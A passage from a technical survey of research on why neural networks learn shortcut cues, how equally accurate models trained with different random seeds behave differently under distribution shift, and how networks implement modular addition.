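Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for the direction of the bias. It applies to a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. By this formula, the network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product $\alpha\mu$ of amplification and mean. A cue with a predictivity of 85% has a mean of 1.04, so it outweighs a 90% cue once its amplification is about 1.24 times that of the 90% cue. The derivation assumes little spread within each class and replaces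 the network's exact mathematics with a quadratic approximation. The two sensitivities first differ in a ninth derivative, so the formula is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

Making a cue larger in pixels has a similar effect to amplifying it. In another experiment, the two cues were the colours of a circle and a square at random positions in an image. ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, became more biased towards the circle as the circle grew, and at an availability ratio of 4 it favoured the circle even when the square was more predictive. This could explain why networks often classify by background, which usually fills more of a photograph than the object does.

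To test that on more natural images, Hermann and colleagues used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. They kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and made the background more predictive. Accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell sharply, much more than an optimal classifier's would. Accuracy recovered when they enlarged the bird, deleted patches of the background or removed the background's colour.

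### Four explanations for the preference

Experimenters can control how available a cue is without knowing why training favors available cues. Researchers have proposed four explanations, which make different predictions about what would change the cue a classifier learns to use.

| Explanation | What gives a cue the advantage | What should alter the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | many settings of the weights produce its rule | the architecture, but not the optimiser |
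| Learning speed | it varies strongly across the inputs | the scale of the cue and the length of training |
| Margin | it gives a wide margin with small weights | a loss that doesn't reward wide margins |
| Compression | its rule has a short description | the number of training examples |

### Volume in parameter space

All possible settings of a network's weights form a space with one dimension per weight. In the experiments of Scimeca and colleagues, some regions of this space contain networks that classify by colour, others contain networks that classify by shape, and both kinds have zero training loss. If the colour regions are much larger, training from a random start is more likely to end in one of them.

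Earlier theory suggests that simple rules have larger regions. The probability that randomly chosen weights produce a rule $f$ is at most roughly $2^{-aK(f)+b}$, where $a > 0$ and $b$ are constants and $K(f)$ is the rule's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. Nobody can calculate $K$ exactly, so Scimeca and colleagues estimated it by the number of parameters a small version of ResNet20 needed to learn each cue with less than 1% training error. Colour needed 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. ResNet20 preferred the cues in the same order.

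A more direct measure of the regions' size matched the networks' choice of cue less well. Scimeca and colleagues took a network that classified by one cue, shifted its weights by a random amount, and retrained it on the data in which all cues agreed. They recorded how large the shift had to be before the network stopped using its original cue. Networks that used colour returned to it even after large shifts, and the others gradually switched to colour. But the regions for shape were larger than those for scale, even though ResNet20 had tended to use scale rather than shape. Distance along random directions is also only a rough measure of volume in a space with so many dimensions.

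Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, found that the choice of optimiser affects how much a network relies on a shortcut, which suggests that volume is not the whole explanation. They trained networks to sort coloured handwritten digits into low and high, with colour as the shortcut. Networks trained with smaller batches, meaning fewer examples for each step of the optimiser, relied less on colour, although the architecture and the set of possible rules stayed the same.

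### Learning speed and the neural tangent kernel

The second explanation starts from the order in which a network learns its cues. Its main tool is the neural tangent kernel. For a network with output $f$ and weights $\omega$, this is

$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\omega f(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_\omega f(x').$$

The neural tangent kernel measures how far a small training step on input $x'$ moves the output for input $x$. In the limit of an infinitely wide network, with suitable starting weights, the kernel stays constant during training, which makes training easy to calculate. Its eigenvectors are patterns of outputs over the training set that the network learns independently of one another. With a squared-error loss, the remaining error in pattern $i$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where $\lambda_i$ is the pattern's eigenvalue, $\eta$ the learning rate and $t$ the training time.

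In a linear network the eigenvalues are the variances of the inputs. If two unrelated cues have the same form but one is three times as large, the larger one has nine times the eigenvalue. By the time the network has removed 99% of the error in the larger cue's pattern, about 60% of the error in the smaller cue's pattern remains.

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) applied this to data in which most examples agree with a shortcut, such as images in which 95% of the waterbirds appear against water. They treated the data as clusters of similar examples and proved that, in a linear network, larger clusters give larger eigenvalues. The network therefore learns the cue that most examples share before it learns anything that distinguishes the exceptions.

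Learning a cue first is not the same as relying on it in the end. In the coloured-digit experiment of Li and colleagues, the network picked up colour quickly, but the shape of the digit became dominant later. Lim and colleagues explain why the early cue can nevertheless keep its influence after training. When the cluster centres $\mu_k$ are at right angles to one another, the weight on the direction of cluster $k$ in the best linear rule has the size

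$$w_k = \frac{\pi_k \lVert \mu_k \rVert}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k \lVert \mu_k \rVert^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the examples and $\sigma^2$ is the average variance within clusters. Take four clusters with centres at distance 1, two holding 45% of the examples each and two holding 5% each. With a variance of 1, the weights are 0.31 for the large clusters and 0.05 for the small ones. With a variance of 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.83. So the large clusters dominate only if examples within a cluster differ considerably from one another, as real photographs do. Lim and colleagues saw the same dependence on spread when they trained a small ReLU network on points in a plane.

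They also tested a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on photographs of celebrities. Labels that followed the shortcut aligned better with the large eigenvalues than the true labels did. However, they found these shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so the test doesn't show that the kernel could have identified the shortcut in advance. They also concede that enlarging a cue raises its eigenvalue but can lower its weight in the finished rule, so the eigenvalues are an uncertain guide to what a trained network relies on.

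### Wide margins

Soudry and colleagues showed that gradient descent on cross-entropy moves a linear rule towards the maximum margin. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) applied the corresponding result for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. In their data, one linear cue separates the classes with a single cut and a margin of at least 1, while any number of other cues need several cuts. The cues are independent within each class. They proved that if training converges and some technical conditions hold, every hidden unit ends up depending only on the linear cue.

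Shah and colleagues, however, argue that networks with simplicity bias have margins that are too small. They calculated that a classifier that pooled all $d$ cues would have a margin proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, far wider than the margin of a network using the linear cue alone. The two results are compatible because the two groups define "margin" differently. Shah and colleagues mean the distance an input has to move before the answer changes, while Morwani and colleagues mean the size of the output for the hardest training example when the total size of the weights is fixed. Producing a slab's alternating answers takes several hidden units that partly cancel one another, so for the same total weight, a network's output is larger when it uses a single cut.

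A preference that appears within a few steps cannot come from a slow drift towards the maximum margin. Shah and colleagues proved that a wide network with one hidden layer relies almost entirely on a linear cue, rather than a 3-slab cue, after a number of large-batch steps that does not grow with the size of the problem. They used the hinge loss, which is zero once an example has a sufficient margin, so widening the margin further does not reduce it. They report that the result holds even when the linear cue has a much smaller margin than the 3-slab cue.

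Lim and colleagues tested the margin explanation by adding a penalty on large outputs to cross-entropy:

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-y f(x)}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2} f(x)^2.$$

With this penalty, a network can't keep lowering its loss by widening its margins indefinitely. As $\lambda$ increases, the decision boundary of a linear network approaches the one that squared-error training gives. In an experiment with a small ReLU network, the boundary had reached that point by $\lambda = 1$. Squared-error training doesn't maximise the margin, but the cluster formula shows that it also favours the shortcut. Lim and colleagues conclude that the tendency towards wide margins is not the only cause of shortcut learning. It may still be one cause, since a penalty did change the boundary of networks trained with cross-entropy.

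### Compression and the amount of data

None of these three explanations gives much of a role to the number of training examples. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, make it central. They compare training to sending someone the labels of a data set in as few bits as possible, when the recipient already has the inputs. The sender can transmit a rule and then correct its mistakes. For a rule $p$ and $N$ examples, the expected cost is

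$$L(p) + N \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and the second term is the cost of encoding the labels with its help. The description is a one-off cost, while imperfect predictions cost something on every example. A crude but simple rule is therefore cheapest for a small data set, and a complex and accurate one for a large data set.

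Suppose the images are digits that carry two misleading cues, a colour and a watermark. A rule that uses the colour takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits per label to encode. A rule that uses the digit takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.2. A third rule also uses the watermark, which takes 10,000 bits and leaves 0.1. These invented figures give the following totals in bits.

| Training examples | Colour rule | Digit rule | Digit and watermark rule |
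|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 1,200 | 10,100 |
| 10,000 | 5,100 | 3,000 | 11,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,100 | 201,000 | 110,000 |

The favoured rule changes from colour to digit at 3,000 examples, and from digit to watermark at 90,000, so adding data removes one shortcut and later introduces another. If the watermark shows where an image came from, the watermark rule is the most accurate on data like the training data, but it may fail on images from a new source. A training set of between 3,000 and 90,000 examples would give a sounder rule than a larger one.

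In separate experiments, Marty and colleagues tested both switches on coloured digits. The network had to classify each digit as low or high. The colour was a simple cue, and the watermark was one of a set of random patterns in the last column of pixels, which the network had to learn one by one. To estimate the description length of each rule, they trained networks on data in which only one cue was informative and added up the extra loss on new examples until learning levelled off. By this measure, a cue is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

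Marty and colleagues then trained networks on data with competing cues, at many training set sizes, and recorded where the dominant cue changed. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. When the colour was less reliable, the networks stopped relying on it with less data, and adding more watermark patterns increased the data needed for the switch to the watermark. In the watermark experiment, reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate amounts of data and then declined. The networks changed over gradually, whereas an ideal compressor would switch all at once. Marty and colleagues attribute this difference to their assumption that each candidate rule uses separate cues, while a real network can mix them.

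The description lengths come from the learning curves of neural networks, so the high correlation shows that how fast networks learn each cue alone predicts which cue they rely on when more than one is available. This is a narrower claim than "networks are compressors". Why networks learn colour faster than digit shape remains unexplained, though the kernel may be part of the answer.

The compression account also applies to the noisy linear cue of Shah and colleagues, which leaves 10% of the labels to chance. Encoding those labels takes an average of 0.1 bits per training example. If a network needs $n$ examples to learn the slabs, at up to 1 bit each, using the slabs could start to save bits overall only at around $10n$ examples. A training set large enough to learn the slabs on their own may thus be too small to make a network switch to them. When the simple cue is perfect, the complex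 cues save nothing, and no amount of data should lead a network to adopt them.

### When networks use the complex cue as well

If a simple cue only partly determines the label, networks may use a complex cue to determine the rest. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) trained a network on images that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and the correct label was always what the photograph showed. The digit 1 appeared only with cars and cats, and the other digit only with trucks and dogs. The digit therefore narrowed four labels to two, and the network needed the photograph to choose between them.

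In the test images, Du combined every digit with every kind of photograph. When the digit was 1, the network answered "car" or "cat" 99.73% of the time, whatever the photograph showed. Given a dog with a 1, it answered "cat" 99% of the time. It had used the digit to pick the pair of labels, and then the photograph to tell vehicles from animals. Its overall accuracy was only 49%, about as expected when half of the combinations did not match the training arrangement. But it distinguished vehicles from animals 97% of the time, compared with 98% for a network trained on the photographs alone.

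When Du let the digit decide the label instead, the network relied on it almost completely. These results suggest that networks add a complex cue when a simpler one leaves errors to correct. But the networks of Shah and colleagues seem to have memorised the exceptions to the simpler cue instead of learning the slabs. Du also warns that such a neat order of decisions may be hard to find outside data built to produce it.

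### From planted cues to natural data

The most extreme results come from data in which one simple cue predicts every label, so a network that uses that cue makes no errors to learn from. Most natural cues agree only some of the time. When there are exceptions, the cue the network learns depends on the number of examples, how much they vary within a class, and the batch size. Experiments with perfectly matched cues therefore show which cue a network learns most readily, which may differ from the one it would use on ordinary data.

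Nobody can count the cuts needed for a rule based on the shape of a cow, and Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that misleading cues in real data are the simple ones. A bias towards simplicity helps when the simplest cue is the intended one. Scimeca and colleagues point out that earlier theorists proposed such a bias to explain why networks generalise as well as they do. Experiments on networks alone also cannot show that a person would have chosen differently. That requires testing people on the same images.

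Morwani and colleagues looked for simplicity bias in natural photographs without planting or naming any cue. They tested whether a network with one hidden layer responds to only a few directions in its input. They took those directions from one input and everything else from another, then checked whether the network's answer for the mixture matched its answer for the first input. On Waterbirds and a dataset of everyday objects, they found a few directions that passed this test, and a second network trained without those directions could still classify the images well. The first network had therefore left useful information unused in natural images too. But a direction is a weighted mixture of many input values, not a named feature, so the test can't show whether the network relied on the bird or the water.

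## Comparing many trained models: equal scores, different behaviour

Ordinary text and photographs contain no planted cues, so experimenters can't list the rules that would fit them. To test whether the training data determine which rule a model learns, they can instead train the same model many times, varying only the random parts of training, and compare how the resulting models behave on inputs unlike the training data.

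### The retraining design

D'Amour and colleagues look for underspecification by retraining a model with new random seeds, which developers normally choose arbitrarily. They confirm that the models' in-distribution scores are nearly equal, then run the same stress tests on every model.

A stress test can score a model separately on subgroups, such as patients with different skin types, or on data from a changed source, such as photographs from a new camera. It can also compare the model's answers to two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the gender of a pronoun.

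D'Amour and colleagues then check whether stress-test scores vary more than ordinary scores. They also check whether ordinary scores predict stress-test scores, in which case developers can keep the model with the best ordinary score. They measure this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when both scores put the models in the same order and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Finally, they check whether the differences between models could be due to luck, since equally good models will get slightly different scores on a small test.

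Training with a few dozen random seeds produces only some of the models that would score well. Every run may also learn the same shortcut, as in the two-cue task, so similar results across runs don't show that only one rule fits the data.

### One hundred versions of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, ran the experiment on a language task in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They started from BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large body of text, and added a small classifier on top. They fine-tuned 100 copies of the whole network, training each one further on labelled sentence pairs. Every copy started with the same BERT weights, and only the classifier's starting weights and the order of the examples differed.

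All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out sentence pairs. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the sentence pairs. If their errors had been unrelated, models with this accuracy would have agreed on only about 72%, so the models had learned much in common.

The stress test was a dataset called HANS, which targets three shortcuts. The first is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. The second is to assume that it implies any unbroken run of its words, and the third that it implies any complete grammatical unit within it, such as a clause. A model using the first shortcut will conclude from "The doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. The table gives the scores of the 100 models on five kinds of sentence pair for which that shortcut gives the wrong answer.

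| What misleads the shortcut | Lowest score | Mean | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase ("the judge behind the manager") | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause ("the banker who the tourists saw") | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive verb | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Accuracy on swapped subjects and objects ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. HANS accepts only two answers, so random guessing would score 50%. The typical model scored far below that, and even the best one got a third of the swaps wrong, although people find them simple. How heavily a model relied on the shortcut depended on its random seed, but no seed produced a rule close to a person's.

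The wide spread was also largely confined to these pairs. McCoy and colleagues divide HANS into six broad categories and found reasonably consistent scores in the other five. Whatever the seed, the models did poorly on pairs designed to defeat the second and third shortcuts, averaging 5% and 13%, with maximum scores of 14% and 24%.

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger version of BERT, training five models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuning each one 20 times. Scores on the standard test again stayed within about one percentage point of one another, and their rank correlation with the HANS scores was only 0.07. Their correlation with scores on a test with spelling errors was about 0.4, so standard scores do predict some kinds of robustness. On many of the tests, models that shared the same original training resembled one another more than they resembled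 the other models, so fine-tuning doesn't erase chance differences from that training.

The strength of social stereotypes also varied among models with similar scores. D'Amour and colleagues tested 100 models fine-tuned to rate how similar two sentences are. For many professions, they compared a model's rating for a pair such as "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with its rating when "woman" was replaced by "man". They then correlated the difference with the actual share of women in each profession. That correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, while their agreement with human similarity ratings stayed between 0.87 and 0.90, so a model evidently did not need the strong association to be accurate.

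D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test score should be treated as a property of one trained model, not of its architecture. The larger BERT has 340 million parameters, far fewer than the leading language models of 2026, so we can't infer from these figures how much the seed matters in those newer models.

### Two regions of low loss

The HANS scores could reflect a continuous range of rules or a few distinct ones. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) investigated this using the 100 models that McCoy and colleagues had published. They took the weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ of two models and calculated the loss of the mixtures

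$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

If the loss stays low along the whole line, the two models lie in the same low-loss region, or basin. If it rises in between, a barrier separates them.

Juneja and colleagues picked the five models that best resisted the shared-words shortcut and the five that resisted it least. Models within each group were generally well connected, but the loss tended to rise between a model from one group and a model from the other. This barrier appeared in the ordinary loss on data like the training data, so detecting it required no stress test. When they grouped all the models by the barriers between them, a model's position relative to the two groups predicted its resistance to the shortcut. The sharpness of the loss around a model, which some researchers associate with poor generalisation, was a much weaker predictor.

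Models in both basins learned a shortcut rather than the intended rule, and which shortcut they learned depended on the seed. Models in the larger basin took some account of grammar and did better on swapped sentences, but they tended to rely on the shortcut based on complete grammatical units. Models in the smaller basin treated a sentence more like an unordered set of words.

More training did not help much. Juneja and colleagues tracked models as they trained on a second task, which was to decide whether two questions have the same meaning. Models near the boundary between groups sometimes drifted into the better group, but those near the centre of a group became more firmly part of it.

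They acknowledge that the two groups of sentence models also differed in in-distribution scores, so their accuracy is not perfectly matched. The barriers are also only on straight lines between models. Earlier work found that curved paths of low loss usually connect trained networks, so the groups are in "separate regions" only in a limited sense.

### Fifty image classifiers

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also fine-tuned a much larger network, Big Transfer (BiT), 30 times from the same pretrained weights. They stress-tested the models on ImageNet photographs with artificial damage at the highest of several strengths, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent and the standard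 deviation across models in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | Standard deviation | BiT | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.1 | 86.2 | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |
| Contrast changed | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| Brightness changed | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 | 52.0 | 0.5 |

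Across the 50 ResNet-50 models, the standard deviation of accuracy rose from 0.1 percentage points on clean images to 2.4 on pixelated ones. Accuracy on clean images did not reliably predict which models would be most accurate on damaged images. But the 2.4-point spread is small compared with the 56 points that the average model lost on pixelated images. Most of that loss was common to all 50 models, and a different seed would not have avoided it.

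The larger network did better on every test, but its models were not consistently more alike. The spread among them shrank on pixelated images but more than doubled when the contrast changed.

The spread on ObjectNet was even smaller, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. D'Amour and colleagues tested whether random errors among equally good models could explain it, and found this unlikely for ResNet-50 (p = 0.002). The same test on ordinary ImageNet gave p = 0.203. The differences on ObjectNet are therefore probably real, but they would hardly matter to a user.

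Models with similar average scores can disagree about individual pictures. Two ResNet-50 models gave different labels to 16% of ImageNet photographs and 51% of ObjectNet photographs. Part of this difference comes from the choice of categories. ObjectNet shares only 113 categories with ImageNet, and the models disagreed on 24.5% of the ImageNet photographs in those categories. The models also make many more errors on ObjectNet, and two models that are both wrong can easily choose different wrong labels. On both full datasets, the disagreement rate is about two-thirds of the error rate, so the higher disagreement on ObjectNet may reflect little more than the larger number of errors.

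In a different visual task, the seed determined whether a network learned a nearly sound rule or a poor one. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, fine-tuned networks to decide whether two objects in an image are identical. They started from networks that had learned to match pictures with captions, a method called CLIP. Of five vision transformers fine-tuned on random black outlines, four scored nearly 100% on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects, none of which had appeared in the fine-tuning, and the fifth did much worse. Two of five convolutional networks fine-tuned on handwritten characters also fell well behind the others. These samples are small, and the split appeared in only two of the many combinations of network and training data. More often, a suitable pretrained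 network learned a rule that carried over to new kinds of image.

### Cameras, skin types and genes

D'Amour and colleagues also tested medical models intended for real use, including one that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They fine-tuned it ten times with different seeds and tested the resulting models on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. The ability to tell diseased from healthy eyes varied more from model to model on these images than on the standard test. Some extra variation was likely because there were only 287 images from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard test. The increase was larger than sampling error would readily explain (one-sided p = 0.007), but the result comes from only one camera type and ten models.

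A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the eyes to which it assigns a 70% risk turn out to be diseased. Two of the ten models had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but markedly different calibration on the new one. A clinic that relied on the predicted risks could therefore make different decisions depending on which model it used, even though the two looked interchangeable in testing.

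The results for skin conditions are weak, and D'Amour and colleagues call them exploratory. They fine-tuned ten models and compared the spread of their accuracy across four skin types with the spread in random groups of the same size. The spread stood out for only one skin type (p = 0.03), and the other three were consistent with noise. Four independent tests on noise would produce at least one result that strong about 11% of the time.

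The genetics experiment used polygenic risk scores, which predict a trait by adding up small contributions from many genetic variants. It involved no neural networks or random seeds. Many variants nearly always occur together, so it is hard to tell from the data which of them affects the trait, much as shape could not be separated from location in the training images for the stars and moons task. Analysts therefore group variants that occur together and keep one from each group.

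D'Amour and colleagues used a large British health database to build 1,000 scores that predict pressure inside the eye, each from a different selection of representative genetic variants. The scores all had similar errors on British participants who were not in the training data. Their errors varied far more on participants classed as "non-British", and the rank correlation between errors in the two groups was only 0.135. A standard method for choosing the variants did slightly better than random choice for the British group but no better for the "non-British" group.

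### Measuring disagreement

Equally accurate models can also disagree about ordinary inputs, even without distribution shift. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. It matters most when models classify people, because someone's treatment may depend on which of several equally accurate models an institution happened to adopt.

Apicella and colleagues describe two established measures. Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least two models in the set disagree. Discrepancy is the largest number of predictions that can change when one model in the set replaces another. A third measure, self-consistency, uses all the pairs of models. For $K$ models $h_1, \ldots, h_K$ and an input $x$, it is

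$$SC(x) = \frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}[h_i(x) = h_j(x)],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two models agree and 0 if they do not. This is the probability that two models picked at random give $x$ the same label. Subtracting its average over all inputs from 1 gives the mean pairwise disagreement.

The measures can differ widely for the same models. Suppose that 100 models classify a set of people, and for each person exactly one model gives a different label from the other 99. Ambiguity is 100%, because the models' labels differ for every person, but the mean pairwise disagreement is only 2%. Adding models to a set can never lower its ambiguity, so an ambiguity figure means little without the number of models.

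Two models may also reach the same label from different evidence, which none of these measures can detect. Apicella and colleagues looked for this by listing the input features estimated to matter most to each prediction, then measuring how much the lists overlapped between models that agreed on the label. On tabular data, overlap was generally lowest when the starting weights were changed. The source of randomness made less difference on images. They caution that such lists don't establish that two models work by different mechanisms.

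### Seventy-eight ways to predict reoffending

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examines RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. The researchers used records of 17,542 releases to search for scoring systems that add up whole-number points for 43 characteristics. They required that worse indicators never lower a person's risk score, and they favoured systems with similar error rates across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. Starting from ten solutions, they found 78 systems that performed almost equally well on the training data.

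The points for a given characteristic varied considerably among the 78 systems, but the predictions varied much less. For a random person released in 2019, two randomly chosen systems made the same prediction 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people. The table compares this agreement with that of the 100 BERT models on their ordinary test.

| Measure | BERT, 100 models | Reoffending, 78 models |
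|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which some models disagree (ambiguity) | at least 28% | about 30% |
| Mean pairwise disagreement | 7% | 9% |

Singh and Castillo also calculated the lowest possible average agreement for a set of models with a given error rate. For two-class tasks and large sets, it is close to $1 - 2L(1-L)$, where $L$ is the average error rate. This is also how often two models would agree if their errors were unrelated. At an error rate of 35%, roughly that of their scoring systems before the adjustment for group differences, the minimum is about 54%. Agreement of 91% is far higher because the models mostly misclassify the same people, so a person can get the same answer from every model and still be misclassified.

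Earlier work on predicting reoffending, including studies of COMPAS data, often found more disagreement. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements ruled out many of the models that would have disagreed. Their search may also have missed some, since it began from only ten solutions and did not list every good model. Even so, their result is a reason not to infer different behaviour from different weights.

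The label still depends on the choice of model for 30% of the people in the test (about 560 of 1,881), and most of these cases lie close to the dividing line between the two labels. Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk that any of the 78 models assigns. Compared with the average single scoring system from the first stage of their search, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as risks from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%.

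### Accuracy on the line

The most important evidence on the other side comes from a much broader comparison, *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and measured their accuracy both on data like the training data and on shifted data. They plotted one accuracy against the other, on a scale that stretches the regions near 0% and 100%, and fitted a straight line. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

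| Training data | Shifted test | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | New photographs collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | New photographs collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
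| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

On most of these shifts, a model's ordinary score closely predicted its shifted score. Changing a network's size, optimiser, training length or amount of data changed both scores but kept the model near the same line. In the photograph tests, even older methods such as nearest neighbours followed the same line as deep networks. If models with equal scores often had rules that responded very differently to these shifts, the points should have been much more scattered.

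This is compatible with the retraining experiments because a correlation depends on the range of models compared. Suppose shifted accuracy rises by one point for every point of ordinary accuracy, with random scatter around the line that has a standard deviation of 2 points. Across models whose ordinary accuracy has a standard deviation of 20 points, $R^2$ is 400/404, or 0.99. If one of these models is retrained with new seeds and its ordinary accuracy has a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, $R^2$ falls to 0.01/4.01, or about 0.002, even though the line and the scatter are unchanged. A developer can therefore use ordinary accuracy to choose between a weak and a strong model, but it is nearly useless for choosing between two runs of the same model.

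The example has about as much scatter as ResNet-50 showed on pixelated images, which is too little to match the BERT results. BERT's scores on swapped subjects and objects had a standard deviation of 17 points, and that much scatter would reduce $R^2$ across the wide range of models to about 0.58. The near-perfect lines therefore rule out differences of that size on the shifts where they were found. The BERT scores probably varied more because HANS is a different kind of shift. New photographs or fog leave most of the useful cues partly intact, whereas in every misleading HANS sentence pair one particular cue points to the wrong answer.

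A tight line also doesn't show that models use the intended rule. On several of these tests, accuracy fell by a substantial but predictable amount. The result would look much the same if all the models relied on the same shortcut to a similar degree.

### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues report exceptions of their own. The clearest is Camelyon17, a set of breast-tissue images in which models must detect tumours. The shifted test uses images from a hospital absent from the training data, and hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. The variation remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each type of model over ten runs, so the random seed wasn't its only source. Randomly altering the training images reduced the variation considerably but did not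 remove it. Some forms of artificial damage, notably random pixel noise, also produced exceptions on CIFAR-10.

Pretraining can change the line relating ordinary and shifted scores. On the wildlife images, pretrained models followed a different trend from models trained from scratch, so models from the two groups with the same ordinary score tended to have different shifted scores. On the satellite images, both groups followed the same line.

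The relationship can even reverse, with models that have higher ordinary accuracy doing worse after a shift. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed this with networks trained to sort coloured digits into low and high. Colour was the misleading cue, and some of the training labels were deliberately wrong. All the networks trained until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones. When few labels were wrong, networks with higher ordinary accuracy also did better after the shift, but when many were wrong, they did worse.

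The same reversal appeared in more than 400 networks trained on satellite images, with region as the misleading cue and labels corrupted with a probability of 0.5. It disappeared when the labels were clean, so the misleading cue alone was not enough to cause it. It also disappeared when the networks did not fit all the noisy labels, although the positive relationship was then weaker than with clean labels.

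Sanyal and colleagues explain it with a linear rule. To fit a wrong label, the rule has to put weight on inputs irrelevant to the task. Suppose the rule's total for a correctly classified example is 1, and it puts a weight of 0.02 on each of 100 irrelevant inputs. On ordinary data, the contributions of these inputs mostly cancel. A shift that moves each of them by one unit against its weight subtracts 2 from the total and reverses the answer. In their simulations, when some labels were wrong, more training data raised accuracy on ordinary data but lowered it on shifted data, because a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to fit.

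The effect depends on the direction of the shift. If the 100 inputs moved up or down at random, the total would typically change by only about 0.2 and the answer would stay the same. Sanyal and colleagues argue that real shifts will seldom be perfectly neutral, and that a slight tendency to move against the weights can be enough to change the answer when there are many irrelevant inputs. In their image experiments, however, the relationship reversed only when there was heavy label noise and a misleading cue, and the network had fitted every wrong label.

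## Reverse engineering: the procedures found inside networks

To distinguish two models that reach the same answers in different ways, researchers have to work out what the models' weights compute. They call this mechanistic interpretability. It is very hard to do for a network that classifies photographs, so much of the research uses small networks trained on arithmetic.

Researchers often reverse-engineer networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero at a fixed limit, called the modulus, as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 12, 8 + 6 = 2. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) treats the task as classification, with a pair of numbers as the input and each possible answer as a class. Most of the experiments below use a modulus of 59, which gives 59 classes and 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs. Each input has a known answer, so researchers can test a network on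 all of them.

### Two ways to add on a circle

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two procedures that networks use for this task. Both begin with numbers placed around a circle. For modulus 12, each number is 30° further round than the last, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°.

The Clock procedure, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had discovered earlier, adds the angles. The sum of 240° and 180° is 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. The network stores each position as a pair of coordinates, the cosine and sine of the angle. These are (−0.5, −0.87) for 8 and (−1, 0) for 6. Adding the angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$ then requires multiplication:

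$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta = (-0.5)(-1) - (-0.87)(0) = 0.5$$

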